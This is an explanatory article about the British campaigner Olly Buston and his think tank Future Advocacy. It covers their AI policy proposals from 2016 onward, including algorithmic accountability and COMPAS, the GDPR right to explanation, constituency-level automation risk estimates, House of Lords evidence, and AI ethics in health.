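# Olly Buston's views on AI governance, ethics and long-term risk

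## Future Advocacy's first proposals on AI, 2016

Olly Buston is a British campaigner and the founder and chief executive of Future Advocacy, a London think tank and consultancy that began publishing on artificial intelligence (AI) in 2016. He previously campaigned against poverty and slavery. Board Agenda's *Olly Buston*, a short author profile, lists his roles as senior advocacy officer for Oxfam International in Washington, "a key architect" of Make Poverty History (the 2005 British coalition on debt, trade and aid), Europe director of the anti-poverty group ONE for seven years, and director of the anti-slavery movement Walk Free. ITU's *Olly Buston*, a profile from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, adds that he led Oxfam's global education campaign and was an executive director of the Labour Party. Neither profile mentions a technical job.

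Buston was using the name Future Advocacy before the company was incorporated. Its first AI report, "An Intelligent Future?", came out in October 2016, and Companies House's *Company Overview for FUTURE ADVOCACY LTD* gives the incorporation date as 1 December. He also worked on other subjects. According to a later profile, NFU's *Olly Buston, Chief Executive, Future Advocacy*, he had by then led policy and government relations for the chef Jamie Oliver for seven years, and he sat on the data ethics advisory board of a company called Profusion.

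### The debate in October 2016

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) in the same month, on 12 October. In a statement included in WiredGov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot*, Tania Mathias, the committee's interim chair, gave its position that it was "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations" but that careful scrutiny of the ethical, legal and social consequences had to begin at once. She pointed out that AI was then used for narrow tasks, such as recognising speech or playing the board game Go. The Oxford Martin School (2016), whose researchers had given evidence, highlighted the committee's wish for transparency, lack of bias and accountability in AI systems.

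Westminster had already noticed the concerns Buston raised, but he differed in the scale of change he expected. On 13 December 2016 he wrote in Board Agenda, a publication for company directors, that AI could well change life more deeply than the industrial revolution did, and do so faster. He based his argument on where he thought the machines were going, whereas Mathias had based his on what they could then do, and he warned directors that people tend to underestimate long-term change. Even so, he did not call in the article for a new regulator or a general law on AI, so his position on regulation was closer to the committee's than his language might suggest.

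Buston defined intelligence as "problem solving", to which many people would add an ability to learn and adapt. He attributed most of the recent excitement about AI to machine learning, in which programs improve with experience instead of following only rules that a programmer has written.

"An Intelligent Future?" had a wider scope than Buston's article. It is summarised in *An intelligent future?*, a page from Stop Killer Robots, the international campaign against autonomous weapons. The summary covers opportunities in economic growth, public services and scientific discovery, and risks involving jobs, privacy, accountability and military decisions. This account draws on that summary and Buston's article, not on the report's full list of recommendations. According to the article, Future Advocacy expected great disruption to employment and asked the government to commission research into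 which jobs were most at risk by sector, region, age group and gender, and then to plan for retraining, job creation, and financial and psychological support.

The House of Commons Library, which prepares briefings for MPs, cited the report several times in a later paper on AI.

### The black box argument

Buston began his case for accountability by arguing that AI often runs unseen in the background, so people do not know that a computer has influenced a decision about them. His examples included spam filters, share trading and systems that in some places help determine whether the police visit someone.

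Buston thought that even the computer scientists who write the code often struggle to understand exactly how a system reaches its decisions, especially when it uses complicated machine-learning algorithms that change over time. He used the term "black box" for a system whose route from data to decision nobody can follow. He thought closed data made the problem worse, because outsiders cannot test or challenge the results without access to the data.

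These are separate problems, and a remedy for one may do little for the others. Telling people that software has scored them requires no scientific advance. Where data and formulas are secret, the remedy is to disclose them to somebody, perhaps a court or an independent auditor. Where a program is too complicated for its own makers to understand, the remedy is research into how it works, or a decision not to use it where people are owed reasons. Buston grouped these problems together and looked mainly to one remedy, expecting that businesses and others would have to give explanations that people can understand. That remedy is weakest where the programmers themselves do not understand the program, because legislators can demand an explanation even if nobody is able to give one.

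### His example: reoffending software

Buston illustrated the danger with software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. He did not name the product, but his description matches COMPAS, a commercial tool that the investigative newsroom ProPublica had examined that May. COMPAS produces scores from 1 to 10 based on criminal records and answers to a questionnaire.

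Buston wrote that the software was "twice less likely to falsely flag white people", and that for black people the risk of a false flag was double. These are the same comparison stated twice, but the original investigation had two findings, each about a different kind of mistake.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* sets out the method. The reporters used a public records request to get the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They kept those scored before trial, matched them to court records by name and date of birth, and checked who faced a new criminal charge within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and other minor matters. They treated a "medium" or "high" score as a prediction of reoffending. For the 7,214 people with two full years of records, the counts for black and white defendants were these:

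| ProPublica's counts | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did not reoffend, but had a medium or high score | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Reoffended, but had a low score | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Had a medium or high score and did reoffend | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

Buston's sentence should therefore have said that, among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. Among people who did reoffend, white defendants were about 1.7 times as likely as black defendants to have a low-risk score. The evidence also comes from one tool in one county, but Buston wrote about "recidivism software" in general.

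*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) shows that ProPublica mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in its dataset, which raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake makes little difference to the two error rates in the first rows of the table, which are the figures that matter for Buston's point, so it does not vindicate the software.

The maker of COMPAS had a more basic objection. Northpointe, since renamed Equivant, maintains in Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* that the newsroom chose statistics that ignore the different rates at which black and white defendants reoffend. There is real mathematics behind this. Write p for the share of a group that reoffends, V for the share of higher-risk scores that prove right, and M for the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses. Then the share of non-reoffenders with a wrong higher-risk score must equal

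p/(1 − p) × (1 − V)/V × (1 − M).

If V and M are the same for two groups but p differs, the groups must have different false alarm rates. On ProPublica's uncorrected counts, p/(1 − p) is 1.06 for black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. A tool with equal V and equal M would still have wrongly given black non-reoffenders a higher-risk score about 1.6 times as often as white non-reoffenders, compared with the 1.9 times that ProPublica found. Much of the gap would therefore have appeared even in a tool that was even-handed by the company's standard, whether or not that standard is the right one. A new charge is also an imperfect measure of a new crime, and if police watch one group more closely, p itself is biased.

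The case strongly supports the part of the black box argument about the ignorance of those affected. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), the news story that went with the analysis, describes Paul Zilly, a Wisconsin man convicted of stealing a lawnmower and some tools, who first heard of his score at his sentencing hearing. The prosecutor and Zilly's lawyer had agreed on a year in county jail, but the judge, who had seen the score, rejected the deal and imposed two years in state prison.

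The support for Buston's claim about secrecy is more mixed. He wrote that intellectual property law protected the algorithm and that it "was not open to scrutiny". Northpointe did refuse to share its calculations, so neither defendants nor the public could see what was driving the disparity. But ProPublica could test the results without the formula because Florida has strong open-records laws. Publishing the formula would not have ended the dispute with Northpointe, since both sides used the same data and disagreed about which errors count as unfair. COMPAS is also not an example of programmers being unable to explain their own system, because its makers kept the calculation secret for commercial reasons.

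### The right to explanation

Buston thought European law was already starting to make algorithmic decisions more transparent. He wrote that the European Parliament had adopted rules that include a "right to explanation" for algorithmic decisions that "significantly affect" people's lives. He meant the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the Parliament passed in April 2016 and took effect in May 2018.

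Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where the regulation allows such decisions, people can generally ask for a human to step in, give their own view and contest the outcome, but the article does not list a right to an explanation. The phrase "an explanation of the decision reached" appears in a recital, an introductory paragraph that guides interpretation but is not binding by itself. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi based their case against such a right on this in their 2017 paper *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation*. Other articles oblige organisations to give "meaningful information about the logic involved", but they read this as a duty to describe how a system works in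 general, not why it turned down a particular person. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year that information about the logic is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights, and that this amounts to a right to explanation, whatever it is called.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union took a position close to that of Selbst and Powles. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The firm also could not simply cite trade secrets, because a court or regulator has to weigh them against her right of access. By then, the EU had also included a right to explanation of certain individual decisions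 in its AI Act of 2024.

Buston's sentence was too confident as a description of the law in 2016, but it was a fair guess about where European law would go. It fits later British law less well. Britain had left the EU before the ruling, which does not bind British courts. Stephenson Harwood's *AI regulation in the UK* notes that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 revises Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR. The new provisions let organisations use fully automated decisions more freely, except where sensitive data such as health records are involved. Organisations must give people information about significant decisions, a chance to object and access to a human reviewer. People therefore have a right to know that a decision has been made and to contest it, but regulators and courts have yet to settle how much explanation they must be given.

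Even the European version would not have covered Buston's own example. The GDPR leaves criminal justice to a separate directive, and a judge who reads a score before sentencing still makes the decision, at least formally.

### A New Deal on Data

Buston wrote that most people are "clueless" about who collects data on them, what gets collected and why. The law usually relies on consent, which he thought had become a farce of box-ticking. Customers agree to terms without reading them, and they know the company knows this. A signature given this way is no evidence that anyone agreed to anything, and a shorter form would only partly fix that.

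He wanted to replace it with "a 'New Deal On Data' between citizens, business and governments". Alex Pentland, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had been using the phrase since 2009 for a scheme in which people would possess the data about themselves, control its use, and be able to destroy it or pass it on. Buston's version is much looser and reads as a campaigner's call to open negotiations. He asked for clarity about who collects what and why, an argument about the rights of the various parties, ways to find out how organisations store and use personal data, and public debate about future uses nobody can yet foresee. He did not say who should own the data, what companies should be forbidden to do, or who would enforce the deal.

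Buston was more definite about why companies should negotiate. He argued that a settlement would build trust, which would benefit both business and the public, while failure to reach one could undermine confidence in AI and provoke opposition to its use. He also told boards to assume that customers would value firms that take privacy and transparency seriously. He tailored this argument to his audience and offered no evidence for it.

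Later polling gives some support to the claim that mistrust slows the adoption of AI. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* reports that 38% of survey respondents named lack of trust as a barrier to adopting it. This does not show that a company that treats data well will earn more than a rival that does not. There is some reason to doubt that it will, because if one firm's scandal damages confidence in all firms, one firm's good conduct partly benefits its competitors. Buston did not make this point, but it would strengthen his case for a general settlement over letting each board decide for itself.

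### Autonomous weapons

"An Intelligent Future?" also had a section on military AI. It included a British survey in which 50% of respondents supported a ban on fully autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. Stop Killer Robots reports the figure without the sample size, the question wording or how many of the other half were opposed rather than undecided. That last omission matters most, because 50% support would be a clear lead if 20% were opposed, but a near-even split if 45% were.

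A 2013 YouGov poll suggests that many people may have been undecided. It found that 44% of British people supported signing an international agreement to ban such weapons, 27% opposed it and 30% did not know. Future Advocacy's figure is in line with that. In a poll published by Amnesty International (2019), itself a member of the campaign for a ban, 54% of British respondents opposed the weapons. *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, reported that 71% were concerned about them in a survey of more than 4,000 British adults in November 2022. These figures should not be read as a rising trend, because the first poll measured support for a treaty, the second opposition to the weapons and the third concern about them.

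The 50% is a finding about the public, not Buston's own position. He does not discuss autonomous weapons in the Board Agenda article, and on that subject the published summary says only that replacing humans in military decisions "raises profound questions".

Governments have discussed the matter in Geneva since 2014, under the UN convention that restricts certain conventional weapons. They decide by consensus, so a single military power can hold up an agreement. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations in New York, where no state has a veto. The Secretary-General had called for a binding treaty by 2026, but states had not agreed on one by the end of 2025. The Geneva group was due to report to the convention's review conference in 2026.

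## Forecasts of job losses by constituency, 2017 to 2020

In a December 2016 article for Board Agenda, Buston wrote that it was surely a matter of "when", not "if", driverless vehicles would displace many professional drivers. He also thought it quite likely that most call-centre jobs would disappear once AI systems reached a certain level of quality. He said about a million people in Britain did such work, in areas that had already suffered industrial decline. He gave no date for either change and took no position on whether AI would cause mass unemployment. Ten months later, Future Advocacy tried to estimate how many jobs were exposed, and where.

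### The 2017 estimates

Buston was one of the authors of "The Impact of AI in UK Constituencies", which Future Advocacy published in October 2017. The authors did not study local employers. They started from estimates that the accountancy firm PwC had made that March of the share of jobs in each industry at high risk of automation, meaning that machines could technically do them by the early 2030s. For each constituency, they multiplied the number of employees in an industry by PwC's percentage for that industry, added up the results and divided by the total number of employees. With E for the local employees in an industry and r for PwC's rate, the formula is

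share at high risk = (E₁r₁ + E₂r₂ + …) ÷ (E₁ + E₂ + …).

The share of jobs at high risk varies by industry. Left Foot Forward's *Here’s how automation will take up to 40 per cent* lists 56% for transport and storage, 46% for manufacturing and 44% for wholesale and retail, so constituencies with many warehouse jobs get high figures. Hayes and Harlington in west London, which contains Heathrow airport, had the highest rate. Elliott (2017), in the Guardian article *Automation will affect one in five jobs across the UK, says study*, reports that 36,170 of the constituency's 92,150 employees in 2015, or 39.3%, had jobs at high risk. McCall (2017), in *These Are The Areas That Are Most At Risk From Job Automation*, puts Crawley, home of Gatwick airport, second at 37.8% and Edinburgh South last at 21.8%. The national figure was 30%.

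Because r is the same everywhere, the estimates reflect only an area's mix of industries. Each job in a warehouse that has already installed robots counts the same as a job in one where people still move everything by hand.

Buston used the results to argue for planning ahead. "Let's not have a repeat of the collapse of the coal-mining industry," Elliott quotes him as saying. He told Left Foot Forward that no party had "a remotely adequate strategy" for AI, and that automation could greatly increase inequality between regions. The 2017 report also suggested that automation, more than globalisation, had arguably created the conditions for Donald Trump's election and the Brexit vote. Estimates of which jobs machines might do in the 2030s cannot support a claim about votes in 2016. In 2020, Buston and his co-authors wrote more cautiously that it was too early to suggest a causal link between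 digitisation and voting patterns.

### Public worry in 2017 and 2026

Future Advocacy published a YouGov poll alongside the estimates. Only 2% of respondents were very worried that a machine might replace them and 5% were fairly worried, while 28% were worried about jobs in their local area. In *AI and jobs*, a 2018 article for the United Nations programme AI for Good, Future Advocacy took this as a sign that the country urgently needed a deeper debate. But the respondents were not necessarily complacent, because the possibility that a machine could do their job in fifteen years is a weak reason to worry about it now, especially for those close to retirement.

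British workers were much more worried by 2026. In an April survey reported in The Policy Institute at King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), 16% of workers were very worried about AI replacing their own job and 22% were somewhat worried, 38% in all. The rise from 7% to 38% exaggerates the change because the two polls covered different groups. According to Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *The Impact of AI in Welsh Constituencies* (2018), the earlier poll asked 2,108 adults, whether or not they worked, about their "current job role", which many of them would not have had. The 2026 figure covers only the 1,215 workers in a sample of 2,000. If none of the others were worried, 38% of workers would be about 23% of the whole sample, still about three times the 2017 figure. The polls were also run by different firms, with slightly different wording and different minimum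 ages, but these differences seem unlikely to explain a gap that large.

In 2017, PwC estimated the risk at 46% for jobs requiring GCSEs, the exams that English pupils take at 16, and about 12% for jobs requiring an undergraduate degree. But in 2026, 45% of graduate workers were worried, compared with 34% of other workers. Worry is poor evidence about what will happen, but PwC made its estimates more than five years before chatbots that write prose and computer code reached the public.

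### The 2020 update

Pick, Chowdhury and Buston (2020), in *Automation and Britain’s New Political Landscape*, repeated the exercise with employment figures for 2018. They estimated that 8 million jobs in Britain were at high risk by the early 2030s, including 1.2 million in retail, 1.1 million in manufacturing and 800,000 in transport. They were particularly interested in the "red wall", 24 traditionally Labour seats, mostly in the Midlands and the north of England, that the Conservatives had won in December 2019. They estimated that 32% of jobs there were at high risk, compared with 27% nationally.

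The highest figure, 39%, was for Heywood and Middleton, near Manchester. The constituency had about 6,000 jobs in transport, 5,000 in manufacturing and 3,500 in retail. At PwC's rates of 56.4%, 46.4% and 44%, those three industries alone had about 7,200 jobs at high risk.

These were still PwC's rates from March 2017, so the results could not reflect developments in AI over the next three years. Heywood and Middleton overtook Hayes and Harlington because the employment data had changed or had been sorted into industries differently.

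The gap between the red wall and the rest of the country is also less certain than it looks. The paper's breakdown by size of settlement gives 27.2% for the largest cities, its lowest figure, and close to 30% for small and medium towns. A national average of 27% is possible if it counts every job equally and the breakdown counts every constituency equally, but then the typical constituency was probably nearer 28% or 29%. LabourList's *32% of jobs in ‘red wall’ seats at risk of automation* (2020) gave the national figure as 30%, which would leave a gap of only two points.

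The paper mistakenly lists 66,000 of Britain's 3.9 million health jobs, "or 17%", as likely to be automated. 66,000 is 1.7% of 3.9 million, and the 17% rate would give about 663,000 jobs, so the printed figure is probably missing a zero. The mistake makes health work look almost immune to automation, but the method puts more jobs at risk there than in the wholesale trade (520,000).

### How far the method can be trusted

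Pick and colleagues themselves described its main weakness, which is that places with similar industries can have different shares of jobs at high risk. Japan and Germany have a mix of industries fairly similar to Britain's, apart from more manufacturing, yet PwC put 21% of Japanese jobs, 38% of German jobs and 30% of British jobs at high risk. Part of the explanation is that people in the same industry do different work in different countries. Japanese shop staff, for example, spend more time on management and less on manual tasks.

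That is a serious problem for a map based entirely on the mix of industries. Japan and Germany differ by 17 percentage points, about as much as the highest and lowest British constituencies. Shops in Hayes and Edinburgh are surely more alike than shops in Tokyo and Berlin, so the error within Britain should be smaller, but nobody had measured it. The authors asked for more research on this.

The employment survey was also incomplete, as it left out Northern Ireland, farming, and self-employed people not registered for VAT or payroll tax. That last group would include many taxi drivers and couriers, the workers Buston had been most confident about in 2016.

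The national total depends heavily on which estimate of risk is used. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, two Oxford academics, estimated in 2013 that 47% of American jobs were at risk. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, later estimated that 14% of jobs across 32 countries were at risk and that another 32% faced large changes. Future Advocacy acknowledged the OECD's findings in its 2018 article. Rates at the OECD's level would have roughly halved the national total of 8 million.

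The 8 million figure also doesn't account for new jobs, which the paper did not examine in detail. The paper did predict that these would cluster in cities, which would leave the towns further behind than the map suggests. Resolution Foundation's *Adopt, adapt and improve* (2022) argued that Britain's real problems were low investment and slow productivity growth, and that people should worry less about robots taking jobs. The 2020 paper contained some evidence for this view. Britain had 33 robots per 10,000 manufacturing jobs, compared with 150 in Germany and 300 in South Korea. A factory in West Bromwich could close because it automated too little, and the method cannot account for that risk.

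### From "at high risk" to "will be replaced"

Much of the press coverage presented the estimates as predictions. The Week's headline, *Robots to replace one in five workers by 2030*, doesn't mention risk, although the article describes workers who "risk losing their jobs". RT's *Robot invasion of Britain* said a fifth of jobs in every constituency were "destined to go to robots". A local news site's *Watch out Deeside the robots are coming* (2017) said robots and computers would perform up to 37% of jobs in the area by 2030.

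Some writers also misapplied the constituency figures. The Week gave one in five, roughly the share in the least exposed constituency, as the share for workers in general. Left Foot Forward's headline applied the 40% figure for the most exposed constituency to the whole of Britain.

Future Advocacy was partly responsible for the confusion. In the 2020 paper, Buston and his co-authors alternated between calling jobs "at risk" and "likely to be automated", and wrote of industries that automation "will" hit hardest. A journalist who read only the summary could easily have mistaken the 8 million figure for a forecast of redundancies.

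### What Future Advocacy asked for

The 2017 report added to Buston's 2016 calls for research and retraining. It asked for a government paper on education, with more emphasis on creativity and interpersonal skills, and for a migration policy that would let British AI companies recruit abroad after Brexit. It also called for research into new models of income and taxation, including a universal basic income paid regularly to everyone, whether or not they work. According to Tech Monitor, the authors supported a "robot tax" and wanted a national debate about how people would find purpose "in a world with less work".

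Future Advocacy was more specific in its 2018 article, which suggested "well-designed trials" of basic income like those it said were under way in Finland, Scotland and Canada. The 2020 recommendations do not mention basic income. They repeat, almost word for word, the general aim of preventing wealth from collecting in the hands of a few companies that own the robots, and include government reform of income and taxation models to that end. The omission is unexplained, so it is not evidence that Buston had changed his mind.

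The new proposals in 2020 focused on places. They included training centres for renewable energy in exposed areas, better transport and broadband, research into local tax relief for businesses that create jobs, and moving the business ministry from London to the north. These proposals suited a government that had promised to "level up" the regions, but they depended more than retraining does on accurate forecasts of where jobs would be lost, because tax relief in the wrong town is mostly wasted. The government broke up the business ministry in 2023, so the proposal to move it no longer applies in its original form.

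Retraining has had the most success as policy. In July 2026, ministers told MPs about a drive to improve the AI skills of 10 million people, a new AI apprenticeship and a government unit on AI and the future of work (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, summed up the answer on which parts of the economy AI policy was meant to help as "We are figuring it out". The minister Blair McDougall agreed that there was "an element of that".

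### The predictions in 2026

British employers are hiring less, but there is little sign yet of displacement on the scale of the 8 million. Onrec's *UK vacancies fall to lowest non-pandemic level since 2014* (2026) reports 702,000 vacancies between June and August 2026 and an unemployment rate of 4.9%. Business Quarter's *ONS data reveals declining UK job mobility* (2026) cites official figures showing a monthly hiring rate of 3.3% in February, 0.8 percentage points lower than in 2018. The rate at which people leave jobs had also fallen, by 0.6 points. If automation were putting large numbers of people out of work, that rate should have risen, although firms can also automate by not replacing people who leave.

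AI is only one possible cause of the slowdown. The Irish Times' *UK unemployment falls to lowest in a year but vacancies slide* (2026) points to higher labour costs at small businesses. In *'AI is not killing all these jobs'* (Koopman, 2026), LinkedIn's UK head said AI was not the main cause, though LinkedIn belongs to Microsoft, which sells AI.

Call centre employment has fallen, as Buston expected, but most of the jobs still exist. In October 2026, Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* put worldwide employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment had fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, after 62 quarters without a year-on-year fall, and the latest fall was the steepest. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the Philippines, the wider outsourcing industry employed about 1.9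 million people in 2025 and was still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026).

Growth abroad might not help the British towns Buston had in mind. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that AI may be making it easier to trade labour across borders by removing language barriers. If so, a British call centre could lose its work to people in Manila who use AI. The jobs would then be lost as Buston forecast, but to workers abroad rather than to machines.

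The American company Waymo has carried paying passengers in driverless cars since 2020, first near Phoenix and later in other cities. This supports Buston's view that the technology would arrive, but it does not show that many drivers have lost their jobs, least of all in Britain. Taxis are also a small part of the 800,000 transport jobs in the 2020 estimate. Pick and colleagues themselves noted that short-haul trucking, which provides most trucking jobs, is harder to automate than long-haul.

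The constituency estimates run to the early 2030s, so it is too soon to judge them. *Up to three million UK jobs at risk over the next decade*, a more recent report from the education research charity NFER, gives a much lower figure, forecasting that between one and three million jobs in declining occupations will go by 2035. But that is a forecast of jobs that will disappear, while the 8 million was an estimate of jobs that machines could do, so both could be right. Even in the 2030s, employment figures alone will not show whether the 8 million was accurate, because employers may keep people in jobs that machines could do. The figures could be used to test the geographical claim, by showing whether the red wall lost more of its transport, factory and shop jobs than other places did. That would first require reconstructing the old constituencies, because Parliament's boundaries changed in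 2024.

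## Regulation, ethics and public engagement, 2017 to 2019

On 14 November 2017, a month after Future Advocacy published its constituency estimates, Buston took them to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. The Lords had set up the committee that June to consider the economic, ethical and social implications of AI. Buston gave evidence on behalf of Future Advocacy. The other two witnesses were Henrietta Moore, director of the Institute for Global Prosperity at University College London, and Richard Susskind, technology adviser to the Lord Chief Justice.

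Nobody asked Buston about regulation or an ethics framework, so his silence on both that day is not evidence of his views. The committee raised both subjects with other witnesses. It asked Wolfgang Wahlster, head of the German Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence, whether his government saw a need for AI-specific regulation, and he replied that general regulation made no sense. Buston's session came closest to the subject when Viscount Ridley suggested that Brexit might cut away "regulatory barbed wire", and only Susskind replied.

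### Jobs and inequality

Ridley was sceptical about the debate, saying that people had been issuing "bloodcurdling warnings" about automation since the threshing machine and employment had grown anyway. Susskind answered that this time machines would eventually do the new jobs too, though he expected redeployment rather than unemployment in the 2020s. Moore expected many new jobs over the next 20 years and was more worried about their quality and who would get the wealth.

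Buston disputed that earlier automation had been harmless. He said that fascism, communism and the Second World War could arguably be seen as partly the result of inequalities that the Industrial Revolution created. Ridley asked what had been fair about the 18th century, and Buston admitted that his reply "may be quite a weak answer". The answer was weak, but planning is justified without the historical argument, because total employment can grow over a century while a generation of displaced workers gets poorer.

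Buston had taken no position on mass unemployment in his 2016 article, but he now told the peers that "the path of least resistance" was probably more unemployment and more inequality, with people losing their sense of purpose. He thought a future with less work and more human flourishing was achievable, but only with a huge political effort.

Buston and Susskind disagreed about the value of forecasts. Susskind called many predictions of job losses "entirely unreliable", because researchers break today's jobs into tasks and ask which of them a machine could copy, when a new technology may produce the same result in a different way. Surgeons, for example, might lose work to treatments that don't require surgery rather than to surgical robots. This is a fair objection to the constituency figures as well. Buston accepted that everyone was "feeling our way" and that estimates for a single constituency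 were less accurate than national ones. But he thought a 55-year-old long-distance driver in Texas would care more about what would happen to his job than about the design of a new society. His next step would be to bring local employers together and ask whether they were deploying AI, which would have supplied information the constituency formula lacked.

The Bishop of Oxford asked how to prepare the places that would suffer most. Buston wanted better research on regional effects, followed by regional strategies for investment and for financial and psychological support. He also thought that taxing income discourages firms from hiring people, which becomes a bigger problem as machines do more of the work. Tech Monitor had reported that the constituency study supported a "robot tax", but Buston told the Lords that counting robots and taxing them would be "a bit silly", since most automation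 is software. He preferred a wider rethink of tax and welfare, including trials of a universal basic income.

Susskind replied that a basic income and a small tax on robots did not begin to deal with the concentration of wealth. Moore asked who would own the robots, and suggested that a sovereign wealth fund might pay everyone a dividend. They raised the harder question, because a trial can show how people behave when they receive a basic income, but not how a government would pay for one if most of the money went to a handful of companies.

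### Public understanding and data

Baroness Grender asked who should be responsible for making people "worried, or knowledgeable" about AI. Buston cited Future Advocacy's 2017 poll as a sign that the public was less worried or less aware than it might be, and said that government, employers and others should change this. Susskind wanted a public debate led by government, like the one Mary Warnock had led on in vitro fertilisation in the 1980s. Moore thought workers should help design the technology they would have to use, and that they felt left behind partly because nobody had asked them.

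Buston assumed in his answer that it was the public who needed to learn. At a later session the statistician David Spiegelhalter told the committee that the problem was the elite's understanding of technical change, not the public. Buston partly shared this view. He complained that the Commons had mentioned AI only 19 times in the previous year, which was still a record, and that ministers, civil servants and the opposition were not grappling with it enough.

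He also repeated his call for a new deal on data, in more detail than in 2016. He said people should consent to a specific use of their data for a specific period, instead of the default at the time, "You can have my data for eternity and here's my friend's data". Because this could mean even more forms, he suggested software assistants to manage people's permissions. The GDPR, then six months from taking effect, already required organisations to state their purposes and not to keep personal data longer than they needed it, so his proposal was closer to making the coming law work than to replacing it. Lord St John had asked whether people should be paid for their data. Buston did not answer that question, but Susskind doubted that it would be worth the cost of valuing each person's data and paying for it.

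Lord Holmes ended by asking each witness for one recommendation. Susskind proposed a minister for AI, and Moore wanted the committee to focus on distributing the benefits. Buston supported both and repeated the constituency report's call for a white paper on education. He wanted it to encourage girls into science and technology and to make people more resilient. Britain later got a minister for AI, and Kanishka Narayan held the post when he gave the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026).

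### The committee's report of April 2018

Raza (2018), in *AI in healthcare*, counted more than 223 written submissions to the committee, 22 oral sessions and 74 recommendations. Future Advocacy's only known contribution is Buston's oral evidence.

In the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *AI in the UK* (2018), the peers proposed five principles for a shared ethics framework:

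- AI should be for the common good.
- It should be intelligible and fair.
- Nobody should use it to weaken people's data rights or privacy.
- Everyone should have the right to an education that lets them flourish alongside it.
- It should never have the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people.

They thought AI-specific regulation was "not appropriate at this stage". They thought existing regulators should deal with AI in their own sectors, with enough money and powers, and that the principles could underpin a law later if one was needed.

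Some of the recommendations resemble what Buston had asked for, such as investment in retraining, more visas for AI specialists and changes to how companies gather data. Other witnesses wanted similar things, so this is not evidence that he influenced the committee. The report's summary does not recommend the regional strategies he requested, and it treats retraining as a national matter.

The peers were tougher than Buston had been on opaque AI systems. They wrote that regulators might have to ban such systems in sensitive areas of life if companies did not make them more intelligible. In 2016 Buston had expected businesses to explain their systems but had not said what should happen if they couldn't. The committee was much softer on disclosure. It wanted industry to set up a voluntary scheme for telling consumers when AI was making significant decisions about them, though firms with a lot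 to hide have little reason to join one.

David Edgerton, a historian who appeared at the same session as Spiegelhalter, had warned the committee about ethics frameworks in general because he thought people could talk about ethics to avoid economics and politics. The five principles are open to this objection, because agreeing that AI should serve the common good doesn't settle Moore's question about who owns the robots.

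### AI in health

Future Advocacy's most detailed work on ethics was about medicine. Buston, Matthew Fenech and Nika Strukelj wrote its report "Ethical, Social, and Political Challenges of Artificial Intelligence in Health" with the Wellcome Trust, a charity that funds health research. A University of Edinburgh record dates the report to April 2018. Fenech, the think tank's AI project lead and a former NHS research doctor, wanted to avoid "overhyping and under-delivering", according to a profile by the medical and dental defence organisation MDDUS.

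The researchers interviewed clinicians, technologists and ethicists, held focus groups with patients and commissioned a survey of British adults. In the survey, 45% agreed that AI should help diagnose disease, but only 17% wanted it to take on other tasks of doctors and nurses, such as breaking bad news, and 63% opposed this. This method is good for finding out what worries people, but it can't show how often AI harms patients.

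The report raised more questions than it answered. A Japanese translation of its summary, Future Advocacy's *医療における人工知能に関する倫理、社会、政治的な課題* (2018), lists 33 of them under ten headings. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* (Fenech and Buston, 2020) returned to those headings and offered some answers. Fenech wrote the paper, and Buston helped with the original research and reviewed and approved the text. Fenech had by then joined Ada Health, a medical AI company, and declared this as a potential conflict of interest.

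A medical dataset may include millions of people, and researchers may find uses for it that nobody foresaw. Google's software, for instance, learned to tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina. Patients can't give specific consent to unforeseen uses, so Fenech and Buston wanted the health sector to work out whether broad, opt-out or presumed consent would be acceptable. This fits badly with what Buston had told the Lords. If patients could consent only to a specific function for a specific period, researchers would have had to ask them again before using old retinal photographs in this way. The stricter rule may suit a shopping app better than a hospital, but Buston didn't draw that distinction.

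Two of the 2018 questions were whether it matters that an algorithm is a black box if patients do better, and whether doctors would have a duty to use an algorithm that outperformed them. In 2020 Fenech and Buston pointed out that the human brain is also a black box and that people invent reasons for their decisions afterwards, although a patient can question a doctor. They distinguished explaining fully how a model works from explaining only the parts that matter to the person affected. They opposed requiring the full explanation in every case and suggested deeper explanations where the risks are higher or the patients more vulnerable.

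This is a more workable position than Buston's in 2016, because a hospital may be able to tell a patient which factors mattered even if nobody can follow the whole calculation. But such an explanation can be wrong, and it is hard to check against a model that nobody understands. The paper also said that developers and health managers must always tell people when an algorithm makes or helps to make a decision, and that this should be "strictly enforced", whereas the Lords had been content with a voluntary scheme.

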